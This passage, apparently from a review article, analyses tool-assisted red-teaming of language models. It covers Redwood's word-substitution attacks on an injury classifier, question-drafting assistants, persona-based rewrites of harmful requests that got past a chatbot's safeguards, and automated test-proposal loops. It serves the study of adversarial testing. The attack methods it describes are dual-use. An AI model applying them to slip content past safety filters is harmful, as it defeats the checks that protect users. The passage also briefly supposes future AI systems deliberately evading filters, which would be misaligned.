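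These programs lack a reliable check on meaning. A masked language model proposes words that fit the gap, and words with opposite meanings often fit equally well, as "wonderful" and "terrible" do in "a truly ___ film". *BERT-ATTACK* reports that human evaluators found most of the meaning intact after its substitutions. But *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) concluded that taking the masked model's first 48 or 50 candidates does not work without a separate check that the new word is similar to the old one. Crowdworkers in that study were shown 100 substitutions from each of several attacks, and another 100 from each with some surrounding text. The study also found that a high score from an automatic measure of sentence similarity did not guarantee that the meaning was preserved.

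Redwood's contractors had an easier task than these programs in one respect, because a synonym attack has to preserve the meaning of the text. The contractors could change the characters, setting and plot as long as somebody still got hurt, for example by replacing "binoculars" with "rifle". A similarity check would have rejected many useful changes like this, but a person can accept them and reject only those that remove the injury.

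### A session from 0.67 to 0.002

Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one attack on the classifier they had trained on ordinary passages and hand-written attacks. In the original passage, a man looks through binoculars, loses sight of a woman among the rubble, and calls out that there may be a survivor. In the continuation, he adds that he had expected to search over a hundred bodies in that building alone. The classifier scored this passage 0.67 at 3:27 pm.

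| Time | What the writer did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:35 | Accepted suggestions, including "rifle" for "binoculars" | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 3:35 | Typed a mention of the rifle's scope, so that the man could look through it | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Accepted many suggestions throughout the passage | 0.27 | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | Typed a new clause about finding one survivor | 0.066 | 0.11 |
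| 3:46 | Accepted many suggestions near the end | 0.11 | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | Typed a new ending to complete the sentence | 0.0059 | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | Accepted more suggestions near the end | 0.072 | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | Typed a correction to a garbled phrase | 0.0034 | 0.0026 |
| 3:50 | Typed some edits and accepted some suggestions | 0.0026 | 0.002 |

Each of the four rounds of suggestions lowered the score, by factors of between 2.5 and 21. Of the four rounds of typing, one left the score unchanged, two raised it, and one lowered it slightly. The largest rise was twelvefold, at 3:46. Suggestions had left the passage ending partway through a sentence about a "Lone Wanderer", and the writer finished it by saying that this person had clearly survived the attack. The word "attack" may have caused the rise. The next round of suggestions changed the ending so that the wanderer had smuggled people towards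 the border.

The menu ranks words only by their effect on the score, so a word near the top will almost always lower it. Someone repairing a sentence is trying to make it readable, and readable wording may restore the clues that earlier changes removed. The two kinds of edit are still complementary, because the typed repairs added new text for the menu's substitutions. Ziegler and colleagues chose which changes to include in the log, so it illustrates the process but doesn't measure how often each kind of edit helps.

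The log also shows the main danger of the method, because the edits hid the deaths from the classifier partly by making them less clear to human readers too. By the end, the man is ready to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that fog alone". This could mean that he expects to find bodies in the fog, or it could be a bizarre comparison describing how he runs, in which case there may be no bodies at all. The published log does not include a validator's verdict, so this may not be a break.

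A stricter threshold probably made the result stranger. The score first fell below 0.05, the limit for submitting training examples, at 3:46. The writer continued until the score was just below 0.0021, the limit Redwood used when it evaluated this classifier.

### How much time the tools saved

In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ziegler and colleagues report a trial in which contractors attacked two classifiers with and without the tools. They had trained the baseline classifier only on labelled story passages, and the retrained classifier also on 1,492 hand-written attacks, 12,514 machine paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites that contractors had made with the tools. The unaided time of 44 minutes in the table was therefore measured on a classifier already trained on the tools' output.

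| Classifier | Tools | Minutes per break (95% interval) | Breaks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | 20 (16 to 24) | 3.0 |
| Baseline | On | 13 (12 to 14) | 4.6 |
| Retrained | Off | 44 (31 to 67) | 1.4 |
| Retrained | On | 26 (24 to 29) | 2.3 |

With the tools, contractors found about 1.5 times as many breaks per hour in the baseline classifier and 1.7 times as many in the retrained one. At these rates, finding 100 breaks in the baseline takes 33 hours without the tools and 22 with them. For the retrained classifier, it takes 73 hours without them and 43 with them. Contractors also said the work was significantly more frustrating without the tools, which matters if a team wants to keep skilled people.

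Redwood's researchers estimated that 13 minutes of this work cost about $8. At that rate, the tools saved roughly $4 per break against the baseline and $11 against the retrained classifier. The researchers also estimated that labelling 30,000 passages would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents each, so checking a passage with two labels and a tie-break would cost about a dollar. Including validators' time would therefore barely change the comparison at Redwood, although it could matter a great deal for long chatbot conversations.

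In the assisted attacks, each contractor spent at least three days on each of the four versions of the classifier. The starting passages came from a test set that Redwood had not used for training.

Ziegler and colleagues describe the comparison with and without tools as a smaller experiment, and the unaided times are much less certain than the assisted ones. If breaks occur at random, the interval from 31 to 67 minutes is about as wide as 25 or so breaks would produce. If the two conditions are independent, combining the published intervals gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 for the gain against the baseline and 1.1 to 2.5 against the retrained classifier. The true ranges are probably wider, because Ziegler and colleagues say they calculated the intervals for the assisted times by resampling attempts rather than people.

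It is reasonably clear that the tools helped, but the gains of 1.5 and 1.7 are too close together and too uncertain to show that they helped more against the stronger classifier. Encouragingly, the tools remained useful against a classifier trained on thousands of passages written with them.

### The claims of larger gains

An earlier version of the paper reports a much larger speedup. One contractor attacked an intermediate classifier, with instructions to spend up to 30 minutes on each passage and move on sooner if it looked unpromising. The contractor found a break every 20 minutes with the tool, compared with one in three and a half hours without it. Ziegler and colleagues called this a factor of ten and described the experiment as informal.

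A single break is too little data to estimate the unaided rate well. If breaks occur at random, finding one in three and a half hours is compatible with a true average as short as 38 minutes per break, which would make the tool's gain a factor of only 1.9, but also with a gain far greater than ten. The informal test therefore does not contradict the later trial, but it adds little to it. The contractor may also have been unusually dependent on the tool or frustrated by losing it.

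Members of the team later said that the tools had made contractors about twice as fast at finding failures. This rounds up the measured gains, though a factor of two is within the rough range for the retrained classifier. The estimate was for the fairly weak failures that contractors usually found, and the team members guessed that the gain would be much larger for blatant ones.

Shortly after the main experiments, a Redwood researcher used the tools to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a score of 0.001, low enough to pass the filter. This took the researcher less than about an hour and several passes through the text, replacing many of the words with the best suggestion from the tool. Without the suggestions, a writer would have had to guess which of thousands of small changes helped, and do so many times. A blatant injury presumably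 starts with a higher score and so needs more of these steps, which gives the tool more opportunities to save time.

The argument is plausible, but the example doesn't measure the gain. The researcher knew the classifier well, and there is no comparable attempt without the tools. The passage also needed a lot of strange padding, including a string of instructions about boats and night-time spying that the man gives before he dies. The example does show that the tools can find blatant failures in a classifier that usually catches such cases. To measure the gain, validators would have to rate the severity of each injury without knowing whether the writer had used the tools, and researchers would then compare the number of severe injuries with and without them.

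### Borderline injuries and strained prose

This difficulty arises because the classifier is usually right. A good classifier should give a lower score when a word makes an injury less likely or less serious, so that word will appear high on the menu. The ranking does not separate words that exploit a mistake from words that remove some of the injury. Contractors can therefore easily get a low score by making the passage vaguer and stopping just before the injury disappears.

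When Redwood began collecting rewrites for training, labellers said that 40 per cent contained an injury, marked 30 per cent as unsure and rejected 30 per cent. The contractor in the informal test similarly submitted a passage every 7 minutes but found a confirmed break only every 20. Redwood showed contractors the labels on some of their work and monitored how often labellers answered with a definite yes. By the end of collection, labellers said that 70 per cent of rewrites contained an injury, marked 20 per cent as unsure and rejected 10 per cent. Contractors can evidently learn to avoid poor suggestions, but Ziegler and colleagues note that many of the definite injuries were still close to the boundary.

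Two rewrites from the test set show the range. In one, John tells Sara that if he wounds a man, he will text her something about the weather. He then texts her that it will snow. The text has no violent words, but its meaning is clear, and the writer is unlikely to have got the idea of a code from a menu of single words. In the other, a woman cuts a man's throat, and her companion says she struggled with it. She replies that her companion made it look easy yesterday. This implies that someone else's throat was cut the day before, but a reader would notice only if they were looking for it.

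A researcher rated ten rewrites for each of the four versions of the classifier, without knowing which version each rewrite had targeted. The scale ran from 1 for no injury to 10 for a specific injury of the greatest severity. The average was 6.0 for the baseline and 4.6 for the most heavily retrained version, though the difference is uncertain with one rater and 40 passages. If the difference is real, comparing times alone understates how much harder the retrained classifier was to attack, because the failures that took contractors twice as long to find were also milder.

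The menu is not the only cause of changes in meaning. Participants in the film-review study by Mozes and colleagues had no suggested words, yet they often failed to preserve the sentiment too. People trying to lower a score they can see will sometimes change the meaning on their own. Comparing rejection rates with and without the menu would show whether Redwood's suggestions made this more or less common.

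Word substitutions can also make the prose strained. One rewrite describes a patient "snuggly harnessed in bed naked" with "thick cords appended between him and the care mechanisms". In another, a woman's companions ask her, "wherein is your opposite arm, my love?!" Both passages still imply an injury, but hardly anyone would write them. The masked language model proposes words that fit the surrounding text, so once that text contains a few unusual words, later suggestions can drift further from ordinary English.

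Time spent on bizarre continuations is largely wasted if the filter only has to handle those the story generator is likely to write. Redwood encouraged contractors to write coherent English but allowed continuations that the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler told Filan that the team had considered excluding them but did not want to burden contractors with another rule. The team was also interested in future AI systems that might deliberately try to get past a filter, and such a system could produce unusual text to do so. A team concerned only with likely text could display a second score for how natural each version reads, and reject passages that score too far below the original.

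### Labels for doubtful cases

Borderline passages make the validators' job harder. Redwood's labellers disagreed far more often about adversarial passages (10.2 per cent) than about ordinary ones (0.39 per cent), but this partly reflects how rarely ordinary passages mention injuries. Only 2,447 of the 100,033 ordinary test passages were injurious, and labellers had nothing to disagree about in most of the others. For every 100 injurious passages, there were about 16 disagreements in the ordinary set (391 in total) and roughly 12 in the adversarial set, if 84 per cent of adversarial passages were injurious, as in the set of test rewrites. Some of the 391 were probably slips over harmless passages, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the disagreement may have less to do with the tool than with how hard it is to say whether an indirect description counts as an injury.

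A mistake in the final evaluation made the problem worse. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, labellers of the ordinary test passages could not answer "unsure". Redwood then removed the option for the adversarial test passages too, to keep all the test labels consistent. Ziegler and colleagues say that labellers therefore answered "yes" for many fairly borderline passages. This may partly explain why labellers marked 84 per cent of the test rewrites as injurious, compared with 62 per cent of the tool-assisted training rewrites.

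The missing option could have exaggerated the gain from the tools only if they produced a larger share of doubtful cases than unaided writing did. Suppose that 14 of every 84 assisted breaks were doubtful, while every unaided break was definite. Counting only definite breaks would then reduce the gain from about 1.5 to 1.3 against the baseline, and from 1.7 to 1.4 against the retrained classifier. This assumption is deliberately unfavourable to the tools, since unaided contractors wrote borderline passages too. If both conditions had the same share of doubtful cases, counting only definite breaks would increase all the times per break but leave the gains unchanged.

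Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had trained the classifier on a wide definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one. The classifier would then have a safety margin, because it would learn to reject doubtful passages but the researchers would count a failure only when it missed a clear injury. This would also make a trial of tools easier to interpret, because both the contractors and the validators would know what they were looking for. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the injury. A bonus for severe injuries could also help, by giving them a reason to stop replacing words before the passage became ambiguous.

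### Using the method on chatbots

The tool has to give each of the menu's dozens of candidates a numerical score in the time a person is willing to wait after a click. Redwood could do this easily because it owned the target model, which was small and produced a score as its normal output. A chatbot's written replies don't include a score, so if 50 candidates all led to refusals, the tool could not rank them.

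A team can have another model score each reply for harm. But a chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, so the tool needs several replies to each candidate. With 50 candidates, ten replies each and 300 tokens per reply, one click would require 150,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is $1.50 per click, or $45 for a session of 30 clicks. Redwood's contractors cost about $16 for the 26 minutes they needed to break the retrained classifier, so the computing would cost nearly three times as much as the person. The delay after each click could also cancel out the time saved.

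The tool can rank candidates with less computation if the developer provides token probabilities. It can then score each candidate by how likely the chatbot is to begin its reply with a particular phrase, such as one that agrees to the request. This takes one run per candidate and no sampling, but a chatbot can agree in its first sentence and then give a harmless answer. The tool could also rank candidates on a smaller model and send only the best few to the target, but that would help only to the extent that the two models respond to the same words.

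Outsiders may also be banned. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), from the data-labelling company Scale AI, lists detecting and banning malicious users as a defence for deployed models. Fifty versions of a forbidden request that differ by one word are an obvious pattern to look for. A developer can exempt its own red team from such checks, but the team then tests the model without a defence that real attackers would face.

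The method is a better match for the separate classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Like Redwood's filter, these produce a score, and their developers can run them thousands of times with little compute. The gains may not be the same size as for Redwood's filter, though. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of their classifier's failures arose because it was too small to understand the passage. A larger classifier may be harder to mislead by changing one word at a time, but unaided people would also find it harder to fool, so the tool's relative advantage could shrink or grow.

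## Drafts and rewrites written by a generative model

Whereas a word menu helps a person improve an attack they already have, a generative model can write the whole attack or suggest how to rework one, so the person mainly has to judge and repair the result. Bartolo and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of this kind of drafting, which covered 18 ways of giving question writers an assistant in addition to the two unassisted groups described earlier.

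### How the question-answering assistant works

The task was extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by copying a stretch of words from a passage. Crowd workers read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. The target model was the best on the Dynabench leaderboard at the time, and its training data included questions people had written to fool earlier models.

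With the assistant, a worker highlighted an answer and clicked a button, and a draft question appeared. The worker could use it, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. The drafts came from BART, a language model the team had trained to write a question from a passage and an answer. The model chose words partly at random, because always taking the most probable wording produced drafts that were too similar. To avoid delays, the team picked likely answers in each passage beforehand and stored drafts for them. The generator ran live only when a worker had used up the stored drafts or highlighted an answer that had none.

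The team trained one version of the generator on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions whose writers were not trying to fool a model. They trained a second on AdversarialQA, whose questions people had written to fool earlier models, and a third on both collections.

There were also three ways of choosing which draft to show first:

- Likelihood selection starts with the drafts to which the generator gives the highest probability. These tend to be fluent and simple.
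- Adversarial selection runs the target model on the drafts and starts with those where its answer overlaps least with the highlighted one.
- Uncertainty selection also runs the target model, but starts with the drafts on which it has the least confidence in its answer.

The measure of overlap is called F1. If P is the share of words in the target's answer that also appear in the highlighted answer, and R is the share of highlighted words that appear in the target's answer, then:

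F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

One passage says that the ice hockey player Zdeno Chara hit a shot at 105.4 mph. If the worker highlights "105.4 mph" and the target answers "speed of 105.4 mph", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the target instead answers "Zdeno Chara", F1 is 0 and the draft goes to the top of the list.

But a score of 0 doesn't prove the target model failed. If the draft asks who took the shot, "Zdeno Chara" is the right answer and the draft doesn't match the highlighted words. Redwood's word menu had the same weakness. Bartolo and colleagues expected some of the hard drafts to be poor, but hoped these would still give people a useful starting point.

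In some settings a second model suggested the answer too, so the worker began with a complete question and answer and could change either.

The twenty settings consisted of the two unassisted groups, three with an assistant but no instruction to fool a model, nine with both an assistant and that instruction, and six that added suggested answers. The team collected 2,000 validated questions in each setting. It assigned the 1,931 workers to settings at random and did not tell them which generator or selection method they were using. Three validators checked each question. Only workers asked to fool the target could earn the bonus for breaks.

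### Speed and yield

The table compares the unassisted group that was trying to fool the target with the groups that used the generator trained on AdversarialQA.

| Draft selection | Answer suggested | Median seconds per question | Validated model error rate | Seconds per break | Breaks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | No | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood | No | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 | 1.5 |
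| Adversarial | No | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 | 2.9 |
| Uncertainty | No | 72.1 | 5.20% | 1,776 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood | Yes | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 5.4 |
| Uncertainty | Yes | 49.9 | 7.80% | 854 | 4.2 |

The best setting, adversarial selection with suggested answers, produced 7.3 times as many breaks per hour as unassisted work. Most of this gain came from a 5.1-fold rise in the error rate, and the remaining factor of 1.4 came from speed. The average time per question was about 90 seconds without the assistant and 63 with it, calculated by multiplying the seconds per break by the error rate.

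Dividing the median time by the error rate understates the time per break, as it did for the unassisted groups. For the best setting, this calculation gives 467 seconds, but Bartolo and colleagues report 668. Across all twenty settings, the reported time is 24 to 47 per cent longer than the calculated time.

The two headline gains come from different settings. Likelihood selection with suggested answers cut workers' time by 37.4 per cent, from 61.5 to 38.5 seconds, but only tripled the error rate. The fivefold rise in the error rate required adversarial selection, and workers using it were 28 per cent faster. The combined generator reached a slightly higher error rate, 9.53 per cent, but its users were only 8 per cent faster than unassisted workers.

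Without suggested answers, hard drafts slowed people down. All six groups that used adversarial or uncertainty selection had median times 0.5 to 10.6 seconds longer than the unassisted group's. Someone who receives a hard draft has to work out whether the question is good or faulty, and may then have to rewrite it. Despite the extra time, these groups found 1.5 to 3.9 times as many breaks per hour as the unassisted group.

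Suggesting the answer reduced the median time in all six settings where the team tried it, probably because workers no longer had to search the passage. It also raised the error rate in five of the six. The reason for this is less clear, but the store may have held more drafts for suggested answers than for answers people chose themselves, giving the selection method more to choose from. The exception was the combined generator with uncertainty selection, where the error rate fell from 4.87 to 4.48 per cent and each break took slightly longer to find.

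The choice of drafts mattered a great deal for groups that were not told to fool a model. They spent 1,760 seconds per break with the SQuAD generator and adversarial selection, and 8,708 with likelihood selection. Adding the instruction, a live target model and a bonus for beating it cut the time to 3,501 seconds with likelihood selection, but only to 1,750 with adversarial selection. People's own efforts to fool the target therefore made a large difference when the drafts were ordinary and almost none when a program had already picked drafts that the target seemed to get wrong.

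A generator can help a team that has no earlier attacks to train it on. When the generator was trained only on ordinary questions and combined with adversarial selection, people found 2.1 failures per hour without suggested answers, nearly three times the unassisted rate. Training the generator on old attacks raised the rate to 2.9.

### How certain the gains are

An error rate of 1.86 per cent is only about 37 breaks in 2,000 questions, while 9.46 per cent is about 189. If every question were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the fivefold gain would run from about 3.6 to 7.2. The true interval is wider, because each worker wrote several questions and each setting had only about 78 workers on average. The best result of the fifteen settings is also probably due partly to luck. However, workers trying to fool the target succeeded at a higher rate in all fifteen assisted settings than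 without an assistant, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

Validator error is a bigger worry. The validators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because breaks are so rare, even a few mistakes can matter a great deal. If one in every 100 collected questions was faulty but passed validation, and the target model "failed" them all, they would account for more than half of the unassisted error rate. Adversarial selection shows workers more faulty drafts, so such mistakes would probably add more to the assisted error rates. Bartolo and colleagues checked a subset of the questions by hand, which reduces the risk.

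However, breaks per hour leaves out a large reduction in validation work. At an error rate of 1.86 per cent, a team collects about 54 questions for each break, which requires about 161 checks if three validators check each question. At 9.46 per cent, it needs about 32 checks. A team that wanted only breaks could reduce this work further by checking only the questions on which the target's answer differed from the worker's.

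### How much workers relied on the drafts

Workers asked for a draft an average of 0.67 times per question with likelihood selection, 0.83 with uncertainty selection and 0.87 with adversarial selection. The average was 0.73 without suggested answers and 0.91 with them.

An average of 0.67 means that workers wrote at least a third of those questions without asking for a draft, and more than a third if they sometimes asked twice. Even in the settings with suggested answers, they wrote at least 9 per cent without a draft. The gains in the table therefore average over questions written with and without drafts. Drafts may have helped more on the questions where workers used them, but comparing the two sets would not be a fair test because workers chose when to ask.

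The request counts also do not measure how much people changed the drafts. A worker who accepts the first draft unread and one who rewrites it completely each make one request. Workers requested drafts more often when the drafts were harder, which may mean that they were rejecting more of them. Bartolo and colleagues say that the settings with suggested answers resemble validation work, in which people keep requesting questions until they see a satisfactory one.

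People who check a model's drafts may change few of them. In one example from outside adversarial work, GPT-5 wrote 592 questions with answers for *Why Don't You Know?*, a 2026 study of uncertainty in language models. Human checkers accepted 543 as written, edited 48 and rejected one. The drafts may have been very good, or the checkers may have been too lenient. Adding some deliberately faulty drafts would help to tell which.

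### Hints for revising a question

An assistant can also help after the first draft. In *CulturalTeaming*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a system for writing multiple-choice questions that expose gaps in a model's knowledge of different cultures. One question asks what people in a Romanian community commonly do after a death, and the correct answer is eating a special spongy cake.

In the simpler version of the system, people wrote the question and four answer options themselves. They then tested the question on GPT-3.5 Turbo, saw the model's choice and confidence, and revised as often as they liked. They could read general descriptions of revision strategies, such as adding a negation, making an object more specific or including a wrong option that would be right in the United States.

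In the assisted version, people described a situation in a sentence or two, and a language model turned it into a multiple-choice question. GPT-4 then applied the same revision strategies to that question, for example by suggesting "tutor" in place of "teacher". Both groups saw the target's confidence live, so the comparison measures the added effect of drafting and tailored hints.

The study recruited 45 people from a university class for one-hour workshops, but the comparison covers only 27, 12 who used the simpler version and 15 who used the assisted one. The others took part in a pilot or were active for less than 35 minutes. Excluding the less active people could bias the result, because an assistant may affect how long people keep working.

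People with the drafting assistant took 161.8 seconds on average to produce a first version, against 183.4 for people without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the published standard deviations describe differences between people, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 107 seconds saved to 64 seconds lost, so the study could easily have missed a useful saving. The assistant only turned a situation the person had already thought of into a question, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that people without it were planning the wording while they thought of the situation. They suggest that help with finding the situation might be more valuable.

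People who received hints made 10.2 edits per question, compared with 3.0 for those who didn't, and spent 248 seconds revising, compared with 96. These differences were significant at a lenient threshold of p = 0.1. After each person's first question, they shrank, to 8.7 edits compared with 7.5, and were no longer significant. Some of the extra editing may have been people trying out an unfamiliar feature.

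People also felt that the assisted version helped their creativity more, rating it 4.19 out of 5 in the paper's main text (4.13 in its appendix), compared with 3.58 for the simpler version. These ratings measure how people felt, and a person can feel creative while writing questions that are no harder or more varied than before.

### Whether the hints made questions harder

Chiu and colleagues conclude that hints helped people write harder questions, especially after several revisions. Over the first three revisions, questions written without hints became more successful, while those written with hints stayed about level. Beyond four revisions, the questions written with hints improved, and those written without them needed about ten revisions to catch up.

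This comparison is flawed because people decided for themselves when to stop revising. Those who revised a question ten times may have been more persistent or started with a more promising idea. There were also few questions to compare, since each person wrote only a handful and most unassisted questions had few edits. A fairer test would give both groups the same first drafts and the same number of revisions.

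The study also found that assisted people wrote 15.7 per cent more hard questions, but this single result at p = 0.05 is weak evidence given the paper's problems. The paper makes many comparisons without correcting for their number, and describes one difference as significant at p = 0.2. It also defines a hard question inconsistently. In one place, it is a question that at most two of nine models answered correctly, and in another the limit is one model.

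The results on individual models are mixed. The nine models averaged 54.3 per cent accuracy on the 113 unassisted questions and 51.4 per cent on the 139 assisted ones, which include questions from the pilot.

| Model | Unassisted questions | Assisted questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| Mistral Large | 62.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.9% | 53.2% |
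| Mixtral 8x7b | 51.3% | 49.6% |
| Yi 34b | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 70b | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7b | 38.1% | 37.4% |

Six models did worse on the assisted questions, but the two strongest did slightly better. With so few questions, a gap of 11 or 12 points for any one model could be chance, and all of these gaps are smaller. The models also answered the same questions, so the nine results in the table are not independent.

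The assisted group was also no more successful against its target, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, 68 per cent of each assisted person's questions fooled the model, compared with 76 per cent for unassisted people, a difference small enough to be chance. Assisted people also spent longer on each question, 605 seconds compared with 427. Combining these averages gives roughly four claimed failures per hour with the assistant and six without it. The target was so easy to fool that a tool had little room to help, so hints could still be more useful against a stronger model.

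These are only claimed failures, because the person who wrote each question also supplied the correct answer. The researchers checked the format and whether the question named a culture, but nobody else from that culture confirmed the answer. One question was which age is important in a Chinese career, with 20, 25, 30 and 35 as the options. The writer chose 35 because companies often set it as the age limit for newcomers to an industry, but a reasonable person could choose another.

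Independent checking removed over 40 per cent of the questions in the follow-up project, *CulturalBench* (2024). Chiu, Jiang and colleagues used a similar assistant to collect more than 3,000 relevant questions, then asked five people from the region concerned to answer each one. They kept the 1,696 questions for which at least four of the five chose the same option. Of these, 142 had more than one correct answer. The project had no unassisted group, so it is unclear whether the assistant caused any of these problems. But the rejection rate is far larger than the 2.9-point difference between the two sets of questions in the earlier study. If hints made answers even slightly more ambiguous, they could produce that difference without producing more breaks.

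### Drafts that already seem to beat the target

Recent projects often show people only drafts that a program has already tested, which is close to adversarial selection. A team can run the tests overnight, so the delays that make a word menu impractical for chatbots matter much less.

An early version used translation to produce the drafts. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) collected German text meant to fool a hate speech classifier. In the first round, people wrote 2,209 examples of their own. In the second, the team machine-translated English attacks, kept those that appeared to fool the classifier, and asked people to check them. People checked 3,996 translations in that round and wrote only 138 new examples.

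The team did not run a comparison to test whether this support made people more productive. The classifier misjudged 41.3 per cent of the examples people wrote in the first round and 34.5 per cent in the second, but the team retrained it between rounds. The translations fooled it nearly every time only because the team had discarded those that did not.

Current language models can produce longer drafts. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) used them to write whole conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake. In one example, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A chatbot fails if it suggests a recipe with nuts.

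One model plans the conversation, another plays the user and a third replies as the chatbot. The planning model adjusts its strategy after each reply and stops when it detects a failure. The system discards conversations that reach the maximum length without a failure. People then check that the remaining conversations are realistic and that the failures are fair, and edit or reject those that fall short. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it and two further layers of reviewers approved it. The final set has 273 conversations, on which the best model was right 41.4 per cent of the time.

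The human check was necessary because models judged these failures poorly. When a model judged a reply from the full conversation, it agreed with experienced raters only 36 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 93 per cent when a person had written a yes-or-no question for that conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues introduced machine drafting to reduce the cost of expert work but did not compare it with experts writing conversations from scratch, so the saving is unknown.

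*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a successor for spoken conversations, gives people an outline of a likely failure instead of a finished draft, and they record the conversation themselves. People used an outline in 65 per cent of the conversations they attempted. This shows only that they were willing to use the outlines, although the paper treats it as a sign that the outlines were effective. Comparing how often the model failed in conversations with and without an outline would be more informative, ideally with outlines assigned at random.

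### Rewrites from current models

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tested a system in which the user describes a character, such as a product designer or a spy, and a language model rewrites a harmful request in that character's voice. The user can edit the result or ask for suggestions. One suggestion was to present a request as the choreography for a dance, and a participant who developed this idea got past the target model's safeguards.

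Eleven people who test generative AI professionally tried the system. They first spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, then 10 minutes with a tool that offered set categories of attack, and finally 30 minutes with the character-based system. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the benefit of the system from practice, because everyone followed the same order. The greater length of the last session could also have affected the results.

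Deng and colleagues found that people who made more edits to the generative model's rewrites had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while people who wrote more characters had fewer (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times. They suggest that editing is a better use of time than writing more.

This is plausible, but both correlations could arise even if an edit was no more useful than a new character. Each edited prompt is another chance to succeed, so people who edit more will tend to have more successes. Time spent on characters also leaves less time for attacks. Successes per edit or per minute would be a better guide. The count of successes is also a little uncertain, because the paper lists no successes in this analysis for the participant with the choreography idea.

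In interviews, participants said that suggestions helped when they were repeating themselves, even if they did not follow the suggestions. One participant held back when writing as "I" and found it easier to push further with an invented character. Another noticed that many of the rewrites sounded like an outsider describing a group. A rewrite can therefore give a person a new direction and still need that person's knowledge to be convincing.

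Only a few recent studies include a comparison group. Park and colleagues' trial of machine-generated attack ideas, described earlier, is one, but its detector may have influenced what the students counted as a success. The closest other evidence comes from penetration testing, in which people look for security holes in computer systems with the owner's permission. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a controlled study, found that testers with access to language models did better on average than those without.

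The testers with language models also strayed outside the agreed scope much more often. Someone attacking a chatbot could make a similar mistake by accepting a rewrite that draws out a different failure from the one under test. If the team counts that failure as a break, the tool will appear to have helped find the failure under test when it led to a different one.

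## Dividing the work between a person and a model

A person using a drafting assistant still starts each example and then judges it. Teams can also let a model choose inputs, run them, judge the replies and write the report. How much a team should hand over depends on which of these jobs people do better and how long each job takes them.

### From one person to full automation

The table shows who does each job in four arrangements. The two in the middle are both forms of a middle path.

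| Job | Person alone | Test-proposal loop | Agent-run testing | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a failure | Person | Person | Person | Person, once |
| Choose what to test | Person | Both | Person | Model |
| Write the inputs | Person | Mostly model | Model | Model |
| Judge the replies | Person | Person | Model, then a person for flagged cases | Model |

The case for people working without a model's help is that they know what the target model should do. They can test anything they can describe, and they can recognise a failure that nobody defined in advance. When Microsoft introduced a testing tool in 2022, it credited people with this flexibility and noted that automated methods could judge right and wrong only in very restricted cases, such as when a model changes its answer to a slightly reworded question. People working alone also follow their own ideas, whereas a model's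 suggestions may lead all its users to try similar tests.

One argument for full automation is that manual work needs skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, while a program can test continuously and at scale (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). Some figures also suggest that programs succeed more often. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed results from Crucible, a collection of red-teaming challenges, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users succeeded in 47.6 per cent of the cases they worked on by hand, 63.1 per cent of the 187 in which they mixed manual and automated sessions, and 76.9 per cent of the 160 they fully automated.

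Those figures are weaker evidence against the middle path than they seem. Users chose their own methods, and only 3 to 5 per cent of them automated anything, so those who did may have been more skilled. Anyone who got stuck working by hand and then wrote a program would count as mixed, so that group could have ended up with more of the harder challenges. A challenge also has a set goal, whereas someone testing a product often has to decide whether an odd reply is a failure.

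The argument for dividing the work is that people and language models have opposite weaknesses. A model can write a hundred tests in the time a person takes to write one, but many will be invalid, which a person can often see at a glance. This argument assumes that people can check tests quickly, which is true for a one-line film review but not for a transcript of an agent coding for several hours.

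### How a test-proposal loop works

The best-known loop of this kind is AdaTest, the tool that Microsoft was introducing. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built it around GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A test in AdaTest consists of an input and a statement about the output, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test gets a failure score, which in this case is the classifier's confidence in the label "negative". One round goes as follows:

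1. The person opens a topic containing a few tests. The target model may pass all of them.
2. The tool picks some of these tests, seven by default, and puts them into a prompt for GPT-3. It favours tests with high failure scores and tends to place them near the end of the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 most. It also allows for variety and chance.
3. GPT-3 writes new tests in the same vein, typically between 25 and 150.
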